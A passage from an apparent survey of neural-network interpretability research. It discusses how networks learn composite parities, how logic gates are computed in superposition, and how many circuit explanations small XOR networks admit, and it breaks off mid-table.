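
A network that computes p1 and p2 for the simple examples could use the same values for the composite ones. This would be reuse across tasks. The node p1 isn't a reused sub-function in the sense of Patil and colleagues, because it has only one outgoing arrow in this graph.

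A network doesn't need p1 or p2 to compute the parity of all six bits. XOR gives the same answer however its inputs are grouped, so the network could combine x1 XOR x4, x2 XOR x5 and x3 XOR x6. It could also add up all six bits and check whether the total is odd.

### Training with and without the simple parities

In their main experiment, Michaud and colleagues used 64 task bits and four sets of four bits, so the composite label was the parity of 16 bits. They trained some perceptrons on composite examples only and others on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Each run used up to two billion examples.

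| Hidden layers | Training examples | Runs that learned the composite |
|---|---|---|
| Two, 128 units each | Composite only | 0 of 40 |
| Two, 128 units each | Simple and composite | 27 of 40 |
| One, 128 units | Simple and composite | 19 of 40 |
| One, 361 units | Simple and composite | 16 of 40 |

The successful runs with two hidden layers usually needed fewer than 200 million examples, only a fifth of them composite. The networks trained on composites alone failed even though they had far more composite examples.

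Michaud and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the first hidden layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them. The network would then never have to learn a 16-bit parity directly. The deeper networks did better and learned much faster, which fits this explanation. Size doesn't explain their advantage, because the network with 361 units has about as many weights as the one with two hidden layers.

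However, nearly half of the runs with one hidden layer succeeded, even though these networks have no later hidden layer in which to combine the four results. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit must come from something other than composing early results in later layers. Training on the simple tasks may just help the network learn which 16 of the 64 positions matter.

A different set of simple tasks could test this. Suppose the composite uses positions 1 to 16, and the simple sets are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {4, 5, 6, 7}, {7, 8, 9, 10}, {10, 11, 12, 13} and {13, 14, 15, 16}. Together they cover every relevant position, but no XOR of their parities gives the composite, because combining all five cancels positions 4, 7, 10 and 13, and leaving any out loses other positions. If networks still learned the composite, knowing which positions matter would probably be enough.

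Some curricula help without teaching any smaller parity. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, prove that a two-layer ReLU network can learn large parities in fewer steps if it trains first on sparse inputs, which are mostly 0s. Such inputs are useful because each relevant bit is correlated with the label. For example, if each bit is 1 with probability 0.1 and the label is a three-bit parity, the label is 1 in 82 percent of the examples where a given relevant bit is 1 and in 18 percent of those where it is 0. The value of an irrelevant bit makes no difference. With evenly balanced bits, the label would be 1 in 50 percent of examples whatever the value of any single bit.

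Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, also find that a good choice of input distributions greatly reduces the computation needed to learn parities. For another class of functions, called Hamming mixtures, they prove that curricula with a limited number of such distributions don't help.

The order in which a network learns tasks is weak evidence that one depends on another. *Physics of Skill Learning* describes a network trained on two unrelated sparse parities, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer one began to improve quickly only after the network had finished learning the common one, and took about twice as long in total rather than ten times. The paper attributes such delays to competition between tasks, in which the task with the larger gradient can largely determine the direction of each step under optimizers like Adam.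 Networks might therefore learn simple parities before composite ones even if the composite ones don't build on them, but competition can't explain why all 40 runs trained on the composite alone failed.

### The merged-staircase result

The theory of when simpler parts help gradient descent is easier to state if the bits are +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. A parity is then a product, and every function of the bits is a weighted sum of products. Take these two targets, whose three variables are hidden among d inputs:

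- z1z2z3
- z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, asked which targets a network with one hidden layer can learn from a number of examples proportional to d. It must be possible to order the target's products so that each adds at most one new variable. The second target meets this condition. The first target fails because its only product introduces three variables at once, and z1 + z1z2z3 fails because its second product adds two.

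The reason is that z1 alone correlates with the second target, so the gradient soon strengthens the weights from z1. Once the hidden units respond to z1, the term z1z2 consistently pushes on the weights from z2, and the same then happens for z3. If the target fails the test, some of the relevant weights stay at zero in the idealised version of training that the paper analyses.

Passing the test is necessary and nearly sufficient. The exceptions are targets with special symmetries, such as z1 + z2 + z1z3 + z2z4, where certain variables remain indistinguishable during training. The proof assumes random, evenly balanced inputs, fresh examples at every step and a fixed number of relevant variables.

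Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz extended their idea in *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023). They define a target's leap as the largest number of new variables that any of its products adds, when the products are taken in the order that makes this number smallest. They conjecture that a target with leap L takes roughly d^(L−1) steps to learn when L is at least 2, and prove a version of this for certain functions of Gaussian inputs. With d = 100, a product of four variables would take about a million steps, ignoring constants. Adding the product of the first two variables to the target would reduce this to about a hundred.

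By analogy, the simple tasks of Michaud and colleagues reduce the leap from 16 to 4, which would lower the estimate from 64¹⁵ steps to 64³, or about 262,000. This is only an analogy because a staircase target sums all its terms in every label, while the simple and composite parities come from separate examples with different control bits.

The test counts new variables and doesn't require a network to build larger products from smaller ones. For example, z1 + z2 + z3 + z4 + z1z2z3z4 passes, although it has no product of two or three variables to build on. The theorem also concerns networks with only one hidden layer, which can't compute z1z2 there and use it in a second. The theorem therefore explains how simpler parts can make a larger parity learnable even if the finished network never reuses their results.

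*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) studies a case where the network does build on earlier results. With eight inputs, for example, the target could contain the products of four pairs of inputs, the two products of four inputs built from those pairs, and the product of all eight. The network is trained one layer at a time. Each layer tests products of a few features that earlier layers have found and keeps those that occur in the target.

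Ren and colleagues prove that this procedure is efficient, and that networks with a fixed number of layers can't approximate some of these targets, given smooth activation functions and limits on width and weights. Such targets therefore require depth, but the reuse comes from the training procedure, so ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts all layers at once, might find a different mechanism.

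### Parities combined by NAND

Because XOR is associative, a parity built from smaller parities is the same function however its bits are grouped. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, instead combine parities with NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. Their task, hierarchical sparse parity, arranges functions in trees. Each node has its own local parity, usually of two bits. A root outputs its local parity, and every other node outputs the NAND of its local parity and its parent's output. The network receives all the bits and a code for one node, and must return that node's output.

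NAND isn't associative. For a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, NAND(NAND(a, b), c) is 0 but NAND(a, NAND(b, c)) is 1. Moving a local parity to a different level of the tree therefore usually changes the function, and the tree can't be reduced to one long parity. But a network still doesn't have to compute the parent's output first, because NAND(NAND(a, b), c) equals (a AND b) OR NOT c, which the network can compute from the three local parities a, b and c.

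NAND also makes the parts easier to find. Knowing one input of an XOR leaves the output completely uncertain if the other input is random. With NAND, a network that knows one input is 0 can be sure the output is 1. In the ±1 notation, with p and q for the two inputs,

NAND = 3/4 + p/4 + q/4 − pq/4

Unlike the 16-bit parity, the label contains each part as a separate term, so composite examples alone provide a signal about the parts.

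Because of this partial information, the loss should fall in steps. The best possible loss is 0.81 bits if the network has learned neither part, 0.5 bits if it has learned one, and 0 if it has learned both. Minniti and colleagues trained a perceptron on 32 such tasks, each combining its own private bit with a three-bit parity shared by eight tasks. On one task, the network had learned the private bit by step 750, and the loss then stayed near 0.5 bits for thousands of steps. The shared parity didn't pass their threshold for a learned part until step 12,550. They note that this was a single run and doesn't establish that the network computes the two parts internally.

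Minniti and colleagues propose that the time a network needs to learn a function is proportional to the function's difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by the share of examples that require it. They first tested the effect of frequency alone, using 64 unrelated two-bit parities. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, and between −0.63 and −0.77 in four repeats, so networks tended to learn common parities earlier.

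They then used trees with two levels and varied how often the children appeared relative to their parents, with three networks for each ratio:

| Child examples per parent example | Children learned before their parents |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

At a ratio of 5, most children can't have depended on the network learning the parent's function first. The result at a ratio of 1.1 doesn't show that they depended on it there, because a network that learned the functions separately would probably also learn the parent first, since a parent involves two bits and a child up to four.

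Minniti and colleagues compared two reconstructions of the loss. One treated each function separately, and the other counted a child as learned only once its parent was learned too. At a ratio of 1.1 the two reconstructions coincided, so the loss curves don't distinguish between them. At a ratio of 5, treating the functions separately fitted better, with a median error of 0.070 bits against 0.136.

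In a deeper hierarchy with 60 functions, frequency again explained most of the differences in learning time, and each extra level added about 14 percent to that time. Minniti and colleagues describe this as a mild slowdown with depth, not as evidence of a strict prerequisite or of reuse. The formula for NAND suggests why the slowdown is so small. Each level adds one two-bit parity that also appears in the label as a separate term, so the leap stays at 2 however deep the node is.

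### Looking for the parts in trained networks

Pruning experiments examine the network after training rather than during it. Michaud and colleagues trained perceptrons with two hidden layers on 18 task bits, divided into six sets of three. The first three sets and their nine-bit composite formed group A, and the other three sets and their composite formed group B. They aimed to prune away B's composite while keeping A's.

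They scored each hidden unit by how much the loss on A's composite changed when they ablated it, and removed the lowest-scoring units first. They then trained the remaining units on A's composite for 1,000 steps, which is too few to learn it from scratch, so any recovery meant that part of the original mechanism had survived.

After pruning to the point where A's composite could only just recover to 98 percent accuracy, a little more training could often still restore some accuracy on B's composite. If the two groups had used separate units, this pruning should have removed B's composite. The outcome depended heavily on the random seed, and in some networks the pruning did remove B's composite permanently.

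Michaud and colleagues got a cleaner separation with a group lasso penalty, which adds up the overall size of each unit's weights and so pushes whole units toward zero. After training for 10,000 more steps on A's composite with this penalty, they could prune more units, and B's composite didn't recover at any level of pruning. This is useful for removing a skill, but the penalty may have rearranged the network, as in the earlier sparsity experiments. Training on A alone for that long might also have damaged B anyway.

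The ablation scores also show that shared units could easily be mistaken for evidence of reuse. Some units had high scores on both a simple parity and its composite, as they would if they carried a result both tasks needed. But some of these units also had high scores on tasks from the other group, which uses none of the same task bits. A unit can therefore matter to two tasks because it serves several skills, rather than because the tasks share an intermediate result.

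An interchange intervention would test reuse across tasks more directly. A researcher could use only simple examples to find the part of the hidden layer that carries the parity of the first set, then replace that part's values on a composite example with its values from another input. If the network reuses the part, the answer should flip only if the first set's parity differs between the two inputs. A network that groups the bits differently would fail this test because no part of it carries that parity on composite examples. A network that counts 1s could pass, so the researcher should also compare the part's values for 100 and 111, which have the same parity but different counts.

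## Many logic gates sharing the same neurons

In the networks that Michaud and colleagues pruned, some units mattered to parities that had no input bits in common. With enough of this sharing, a layer can compute more gates than it has units. This is a form of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. A feature here is a property of the input that is either present or absent, such as a single bit or the AND of two bits. Features in superposition interfere with one another, so the network can recover a feature accurately only if the inputs are sparse, with few features active at once.

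### Twenty-one gates from seven units

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual test case, the Universal-AND task. A network receives m bits, and its hidden layer has to make the AND of every pair available as a weighted sum of its units. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 bits have 4,950 ANDs. The obvious solution uses one unit for each pair, such as ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) for the first two bits.

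If at most two bits are 1, seven units are enough for all 21 ANDs of seven bits. Each unit adds up four of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU:

| Unit | Inputs it adds up |
|---|---|
| u1 | x4, x5, x6, x7 |
| u2 | x2, x3, x6, x7 |
| u3 | x2, x3, x4, x5 |
| u4 | x1, x3, x5, x7 |
| u5 | x1, x3, x4, x6 |
| u6 | x1, x2, x5, x6 |
| u7 | x1, x2, x4, x7 |

Every pair of inputs shares exactly two units, and no two pairs share the same two. The AND of a pair counts as 1 if the average output of its two shared units is above 0.75, and as 0 otherwise. For example, x1 and x2 share u6 and u7. If only x1 and x2 are 1, u6 and u7 output 1 and all other units output 0, so the average for x1 AND x2 is 1. The inputs x1 and x4 share u5 and u7, whose average is 0.5, so x1 AND x4 correctly counts as 0.

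A third active bit is enough to make the code give wrong answers. If x1, x2 and x3 are 1, every unit except u1 outputs 1. Three of the ANDs should be 1, but 15 of the averages are 1, so 12 answers are wrong. The code is exact on the 29 inputs with at most two 1s, whereas using one unit per AND is exact on all 128 inputs.

### A random code for many inputs

Hänni and colleagues replace this hand-picked code with a random one that tolerates more active inputs. For a layer of d units, it works as follows:

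1. Connect each input to each unit with probability p = log²m / √d. Connections have weight 1.
2. Give every unit a constant of −1, so that it responds only when at least two of its inputs are 1.
3. To read off the AND of a pair, average the units connected to both inputs.

On average, log⁴m units connect to both inputs of a pair. Suppose x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. The average for x1 AND x2 should be 0, but some of the pair's units also connect to a third input that is 1, and these activate when they should not. Each such input connects to only a fraction p of the pair's units, and p shrinks as the layer gets wider. Hänni and colleagues prove that a width on the order of log⁸m / ε² keeps every AND within ε of its correct value. The number of ANDs grows with the square of m, so for large enough m there are far more ANDs than units.

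The proof assumes that the inputs are bits, that the number of 1s stays below a fixed limit as m grows, and that someone who knows the weights chooses the read-outs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the formula's log⁸m term is large, about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features with base-2 logarithms. Keeping the error just under 0.5, the most that a threshold can correct, would require about 10¹¹ units, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ for one unit per AND. Keeping it to 0.1 would require 2.5 × 10¹² units, more than one per AND. These figures are only rough because the formula leaves out constant factors, but the proof does not guarantee that networks of today's sizes can use fewer than one unit per AND.

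The construction also covers other gates, because a weighted sum of inputs and ANDs can express them. For example, x1 XOR x2 equals x1 + x2 − 2(x1 AND x2). If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the width has to grow roughly with √m. Errors would build up from layer to layer in a deep network, so Hänni and colleagues add layers in between to clean up the values.

A wide enough layer with random weights provably makes every AND readable. A probe can therefore find x1 AND x2 in an untrained network, so its success isn't evidence that training produced the gate or that later layers use it.

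### The cost of reading the gates

Hidden-layer width measures only part of the resources a network needs. The seven-unit code still needs a separate average and threshold for each of its 21 ANDs. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit prove that, for a broad class of problems, computing n features in superposition takes at least on the order of √(n log n) units and n log n weights.

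Hänni and colleagues' layer can be much narrower than this lower bound because the two results concern different tasks, as Shi, Li and colleagues explain. The lower bound applies to a single architecture that must be able to produce any chosen list of ANDs in any order, so its weights have to encode the choice. The Universal-AND task always requires the same complete list, so the weights have no choice to encode.

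*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler arrangement in which each AND has its own threshold unit and only the stored inputs are in superposition. If 10 of a million features are active, the paper's leading-order formula gives about 1,400 dimensions for getting every AND right with high probability. A badly distorted feature can cause errors in every AND that uses it, so the errors are not independent, and a few rare inputs can cause most of them. When very few features are active, bringing the *expected number* of errors close to zero takes about twice as many dimensions as making it likely that no errors occur.

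### The dense solution that training finds

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the Universal-AND task to see whether they would learn the random code. The main network had 100 inputs, 1,000 ReLU units and a second layer that read off the AND of every pair of inputs. Exactly three inputs were 1 in each example, so only three of the 4,950 ANDs were 1. Newgas gave the rarer cases more weight in the error, because a network that always answered 0 would otherwise have had a very low error. Newgas also used weight decay, which works much like an L2 penalty.

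The network learned a different solution, in which every unit contributes to every AND. Each unit's incoming weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which input got which. For any two inputs, this divides the units into four classes. Newgas calculates how each class responds, using a constant of 0.05 and ignoring the other inputs:

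| x1 | x2 | Both weights positive | Only x1's positive | Only x2's positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The read-out adds the first and last classes, subtracts the middle two and multiplies by 4. The result is 1 in the bottom row and 0 in the others, which is x1 AND x2. The third active input shifts each unit either up by 0.1 or down by 0.25, but these shifts largely cancel when the read-out averages over many units. With 1,000 units, the classes would have about 560, 190, 190 and 60 members.

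A different weighting of the same four classes gives XOR, even though XOR was not a training target. The XOR read-out requires larger weights, so Newgas expects a probe trained with a penalty on large weights to tend to learn simpler features.

Newgas contrasts this dense solution with the sparse connections of Hänni and colleagues and estimates that the dense solution's errors shrink faster as the layer gets wider. The estimate relies on several approximations, and Hänni and colleagues' construction wouldn't be sparse at this size. With natural logarithms, the formula for p gives 0.67 for 100 inputs and 1,000 units, so each input would connect to about two-thirds of the units. The clearer difference is that the learned network has negative weights where the construction has zeros, so a unit can contribute to an AND even if its weights from both inputs are negative.

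The same pattern appeared in networks with 20 to 10,000 units, with more error in the narrow ones. Even the network with 10,000 units didn't use a separate unit for each AND, though it had twice as many as that would require. Newgas suggests that weight decay favours spreading each AND across many units. However, replacing one unit with several scaled-down copies leaves the L2 penalty unchanged, so any reduction in the penalty must come from using the same weights for several ANDs. In the dense solution, the weight from x1 to a unit is used for all 99 ANDs that involve x1.

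The dense solution was less reliable when more inputs were active. When about 10 or more of the 100 inputs were active, some networks, mainly those with no more units than inputs, learned worse solutions. One kind of worse solution returned about 0.4 × (x1 + x2) for x1 AND x2, which gives 0.4 when one bit is 1 and 0.8 when both are.

A forum post on the same experiments, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, adds two variations. Freezing the first layer at random values and training only the read-out gave a similar solution, with an error larger by a constant factor. Much of the network's performance therefore comes from having many different mixtures of the inputs, and learning the first layer only improves on that. When the number of active inputs varied between examples, the weights no longer clustered around two values, so the two-value pattern probably depends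 on the artificial training data.

### How the error measure affects sharing

Earlier evidence that networks learn to share units in this way turned out to have another explanation. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU units to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. This network did better than one that applied ReLU perfectly to 50 inputs and ignored the other 50, so it seemed to be computing 100 functions with 50 units.

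Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the architecture, which in effect mixed a little of the other inputs into each correct answer. Without this mixing, the advantage disappeared. It also disappeared when they trained a network with mixing and then continued training it on unmixed answers, so the mixing hadn't just helped the network find a better solution.

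*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) then trained on the clean task with a different error measure. With the usual squared error, the network learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all of them about equally well. To see why the measure matters, suppose a unit could either serve one function perfectly and leave an error of 1 on another, or serve both with errors of 0.75. The squared errors add up to 1 for the first option and 1.125 for the second, which favours ignoring one function. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.63, which favours sharing.

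Each input in the fourth-power network activated its own set of five to seven units, and each unit belonged to 10 to 12 sets. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the values that one input produced onto the units of another input's set. For every pair of equal-sized sets, the network's strongest output switched to the second input's. This is good evidence that the network uses the sets as codes. But each function takes a single real-valued input, so the network doesn't combine features as a logic gate does. Newgas used root mean squared error and still found sharing, so squared error doesn't always prevent it.

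### Reading a formula from the weights

Even when gates share neurons, a researcher can look for inputs that connect to the same set of neurons. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, call such a set the code for a feature. To compute an AND, the network connects both inputs to every neuron in the AND's code, and each of those neurons computes the AND. Codes can overlap as long as any two have few neurons in common.

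They trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and one output on formulas such as

(x3 AND x11) OR (x9 AND x13) OR … OR (x1 AND x14)

in which each input belongs to exactly one of eight pairs. The inputs x3 and x11 had positive weights to the same six units, numbered 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. The code for x9 AND x13 was units 0, 6, 8 and 14, so the two codes shared units 0 and 6. Inputs from different pairs could still trigger a few units together. When x3 and x4 were both 1, for instance, units 0 and 4 pushed the output toward 1, but unit 3, which had a negative weight to the output, pushed it back toward 0. Units with negative output weights tended to respond when only one input of a pair was 1.

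Adler and colleagues used this regularity to recover the formula from the first-layer weights alone. They list each input's weights to all the hidden units, drop the signs and find the other input whose list correlates with it most closely. That input is its predicted partner. This toy network, which computes (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4), illustrates the method. Its output counts as 1 when the weighted sum exceeds 0.5:

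| Unit | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Constant | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

x1 and x2 have the same absolute weights, 3, 1, 2 and 2, so their correlation is 1. The correlation between x1 and x3 is −0.85. Keeping the signs would reduce the correlation between x1 and x2 to 0.57, because unit 4 gives them opposite weights. The method finds the right pairs even though all four inputs connect to every unit.

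Adler and colleagues varied the number of training examples and the hidden width, matching the formula's size to the width, and used ten random formulas for each combination. With enough examples, the method almost always recovered every pair. It was nearly perfect under the same conditions where the network made few errors on new inputs. With too few examples, the network hadn't learned the formula, so there was less to recover.

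This is a strong result for such a simple method, because 16 inputs can form about two million sets of pairs. But the method assumes that the inputs come in pairs, and it would assign every input a partner even if the formula had no pairs. It also doesn't identify the gate. Swapping x3 and x11 leaves the formula unchanged whether the gate between them is AND, OR or XOR, so a network might treat the two inputs alike in each case. The units' constants provide a clue about the gate. Among units with positive output weights, they averaged −0.61 in networks trained on ANDs and almost 0 in networks trained on a single large OR.

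The gate a unit computes can also differ from the one in the target graph. When Adler and colleagues trained a network on an AND of eight ORs, they expected the hidden units to compute the ORs. Most units instead responded when both inputs of a pair were 0, and any such response pushed the output toward 0. This is the same function, because an OR is 0 exactly when both its inputs are 0. Searching for OR gates without allowing for negation would have shown a mismatch.

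In another experiment, the codes predicted what the network represents on individual inputs. The network was trained to detect whether a string of 128 bits contained four 1s in a row. Adler and colleagues used the weights to extract a code for each position where such a run could occur, then checked which codes were active. The active codes identified the exact set of positions in 83 percent of cases, although the network was trained only to give a yes-or-no answer. When used to give that answer, the codes were wrong about 7 percent of the time and the full network about 1 percent, so the codes explain most but not all of the network's behaviour.

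Most of these networks shared units between gates but computed no more gates than they had units. In layers of 16, 32 and 64 hidden units, errors on four-input ANDs began to rise when the number of ANDs reached the number of units. Adler and colleagues explain this by counting connections. A code unit needs positive weights from all four inputs of its AND, but only about half the weights are positive, and only about half the units have positive output weights. With 32 inputs, 32 units and 32 ANDs, this allows about two code units per AND, which is also the number they found in the trained networks. With fewer code units per AND, the networks began to make errors.

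### When there is no group of units to find

Methods that assign each unit to a single module, as the clustering of Patil and colleagues does, can't describe codes like these. In the seven-unit code, such a method can find at most seven modules for 21 gates. It also has no basis for grouping some units rather than others, since any two units have exactly one AND in common. A researcher could conclude from this wiring that the layer has no structure, even though it computes every gate correctly on sparse inputs.

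Ablation has a similar problem. Removing u7 lowers the averages of six ANDs from 1 to 0.5, so u7 seems to matter a little to many gates and to be essential to none. In Newgas's network, each unit contributes a little to all 4,950 ANDs.

Seven units have only seven independent directions, so 21 gates can't each have a separate one. Looking along different directions therefore isn't enough to separate the gates, although it separated the mixed functions in the tiny AND network of Geiger, Wu and colleagues. An interchange intervention that changes the reading for x1 AND x2 also changes the reading for other gates. Unit pruning could increase this overlap, because it leaves fewer units for the gates to share.

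The gates are easier to find if the researcher compares inputs, as Adler and colleagues did, or looks for a weighted sum of units that matches a chosen gate. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits the weights, rather than the units, into parts. One of its test networks stores many features in a few dimensions, and the correct parts are the columns of a weight matrix, one for each input feature. Several parts can use the same unit. But that network only stores and reconstructs its inputs, so success there doesn't establish that the method can separate overlapping gates.

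A researcher also needs a list of candidate gates to test. With 100 inputs, they could test all 4,950 ANDs of two inputs, but there are 3.9 million ANDs of four.

### Sparse inputs and narrow layers

Computing more gates than there are units depends heavily on sparse inputs, as the seven-unit code and Newgas's networks illustrate. When Bhagat and colleagues made many inputs active at once, their network tended to use one unit for each of half the functions and ignore the rest. Superposition is therefore unlikely to explain the modules that Patil and colleagues failed to find in their Boolean networks. They trained on complete truth tables, in which half the input bits are 1, and their unpruned layers had far more units than the target graphs had gates.

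Sharing units doesn't require a narrow layer. Adler and colleagues found overlapping codes for eight ANDs in a layer of 16 units, even though each AND could have had two units of its own. They suggest that gradient descent finds such solutions because there are many more ways to arrange overlapping codes than separate ones.

Extra width seems to help more when the number of connections is limited. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) doubled the number of units while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same. The codes for the ANDs then overlapped less, and each was clearly visible. Newgas's widest networks had no limit on connections, and every unit still contributed to every AND. Adding an L1 penalty on the weights in the same task would test whether this dense solution persists.

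## Counting every explanation of a network that computes XOR

Patil and colleagues found several valid graphs for one Boolean function, but those graphs came from different pruned networks. A single trained network might still have only one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to list and check every candidate explanation.

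Méloux and colleagues took the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine a single value for each of its parameters. Explanations are identifiable if exactly one explanation of a network's behaviour passes the accepted tests. They call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

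### Two strategies, four searches

The first example is a perceptron that computes XOR, with two input bits, two hidden layers of three units and one output. An explanation has to specify the logic gates that lead from the inputs to the output, and the units that carry out each gate. In the circuit-first strategy, researchers find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, then work out what its units compute. In the algorithm-first strategy, they propose an algorithm, then look for units that hold its intermediate results.

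Each strategy involves two searches:

1. Circuits: run every possible circuit as a separate network, with all other units and connections removed, and keep those that get XOR right.
2. Interpretations: for each of these circuits, list every valid way to assign a logic gate to each unit.
3. Algorithms: list the formulas for XOR that use only AND, OR and negation. A network of this depth has room for 56 of them.
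4. Mappings: for a given formula, try every way of matching its intermediate results with sets of units.

The circuit search relies on circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full network's. A perfect circuit has an error of 0.

An interpretation has to be a consistent mapping. A mapping turns each unit's activation into a bit, for example by counting anything above a threshold as 1. It is consistent if each unit's bit always matches the proposed gate's output on the previous layer's bits.

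The mapping search uses interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of all ordered base and source pairs for which swapping an intermediate result gives the predicted output. Network B's 87.5 percent for g was an IIA score. Two input bits give 16 pairs, and a perfect mapping passes all 16 for every intermediate result. Méloux and colleagues counted only minimal mappings, so they left out any perfect mapping that another already covers.

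### The counts

| Search on the XOR network | Result |
|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 |
| Interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Interpretations in total | 45,543 |
| Perfect minimal mappings for two hand-picked formulas | 159 |

Both formulas had perfect mappings, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

The circuit test rejects most candidates. The network has 18 connections and therefore 262,144 subsets of connections, although many contain no path from input to output. But XOR's truth table has only four rows, and a subnetwork that gave random answers would get all four right one time in 16. A function of more bits would be harder to match by accident. All the Boolean tasks in the paper have two input bits, so the experiments don't show how much adding bits would help.

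Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks on single gates (AND, OR, XOR or implication) and varied the width of the hidden layers. These are the medians:

| | Two units per layer | Five units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit interpretations | 38 | 910,000 |
| Perfect minimal mappings | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one minimal mapping. The medians exclude networks for which a search found nothing. The circuit counts are lower bounds because listing every circuit took too long, so the search covered only circuits that omitted more than 30 percent of the network's components.

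With three units per layer, both kinds of explanation became rarer as the number of gates a network was trained on at once rose from one to four. The counts did not change significantly beyond four gates. A network that computes more gates probably has fewer spare units that could support an alternative explanation of any one gate.

Imperfect training doesn't account for much of the variety. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms with perfect mappings, but not the number of mappings per algorithm. Adding noise to the training inputs, as Patil and colleagues did, cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. The noise made no significant difference to the algorithm-first counts, which averaged about ten mappings across two or three algorithms. The first network's 159 mappings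 therefore don't seem typical.

Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a gate. This is less damaging than finding an explanation in a network that does nothing useful, because these networks do compute the gate somehow.

For a larger example, they trained a classifier to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its early layers have up to 128 units, but they made its last hidden layers only three units wide so that they could list the circuits there. Using the activations that real images produced, they found 3,209 valid circuits in this last part. The whole classifier has at least as many, since each one can be joined to the intact earlier layers. The result shows that realistic inputs don't remove the problem, but it is only weak evidence about larger computations because the part they searched is about as small as the XOR network.

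### How different the explanations are

Two interpretations count separately in the total of 45,543 if they differ at all, even in ways that hardly matter. The paper's appendix lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network of the same size, and most of the differences among them come from two simple sources.

One is that the units aren't binary. The first unit's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are. With a threshold of 0.321, the unit computes NOR, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 0. With a threshold of −0.003, it computes NAND. All four hidden units have three levels like this, so each can be read as two different gates, depending on the threshold. Describing each unit with three values, one for each possible number of 1s in the input, would cover both readings.

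The other source is combinations of values that never occur. The 24 interpretations use only six different sets of thresholds, with four interpretations for each set. Within a set, every unit has the same bit on all four inputs, and the proposed gates differ only where no input ever takes them. For example, let R and S be the bits of the two units in the second hidden layer. One interpretation has NOT R as the output gate and another has S AND NOT R:

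| Inputs | R | S | NOT R | S AND NOT R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An interchange intervention could distinguish the two gates. On the base input (1,1), R is 1 and S is 0. Replacing R with its value from (0,1) makes both R and S 0, and the two gates then predict different outputs. The consistency test involves no interventions, so it accepts both.

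The algorithms found in this network are similar to one another too. Of the 56 formulas, four had perfect mappings, including these two:

- (x1 OR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2)
- NOT ((x1 AND x2) OR NOT (x1 OR x2))

Both formulas mean "at least one input is 1, but not both". The second is the first with its intermediate results negated, and the search located both in the same units. The other two formulas only add a redundant check that at least one input is 1. So there is little doubt about which algorithm the network uses.

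There is more doubt about its location, because x1 OR x2 had a perfect mapping to the first unit of the first hidden layer and another to the third. The following hand-built network shows how two units can both pass:

- u = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)
- v = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- w = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)
- y is 1 when 2 − u − v − w > 0.5

| Inputs | u | v | w | 2 − u − v − w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
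| 01 or 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

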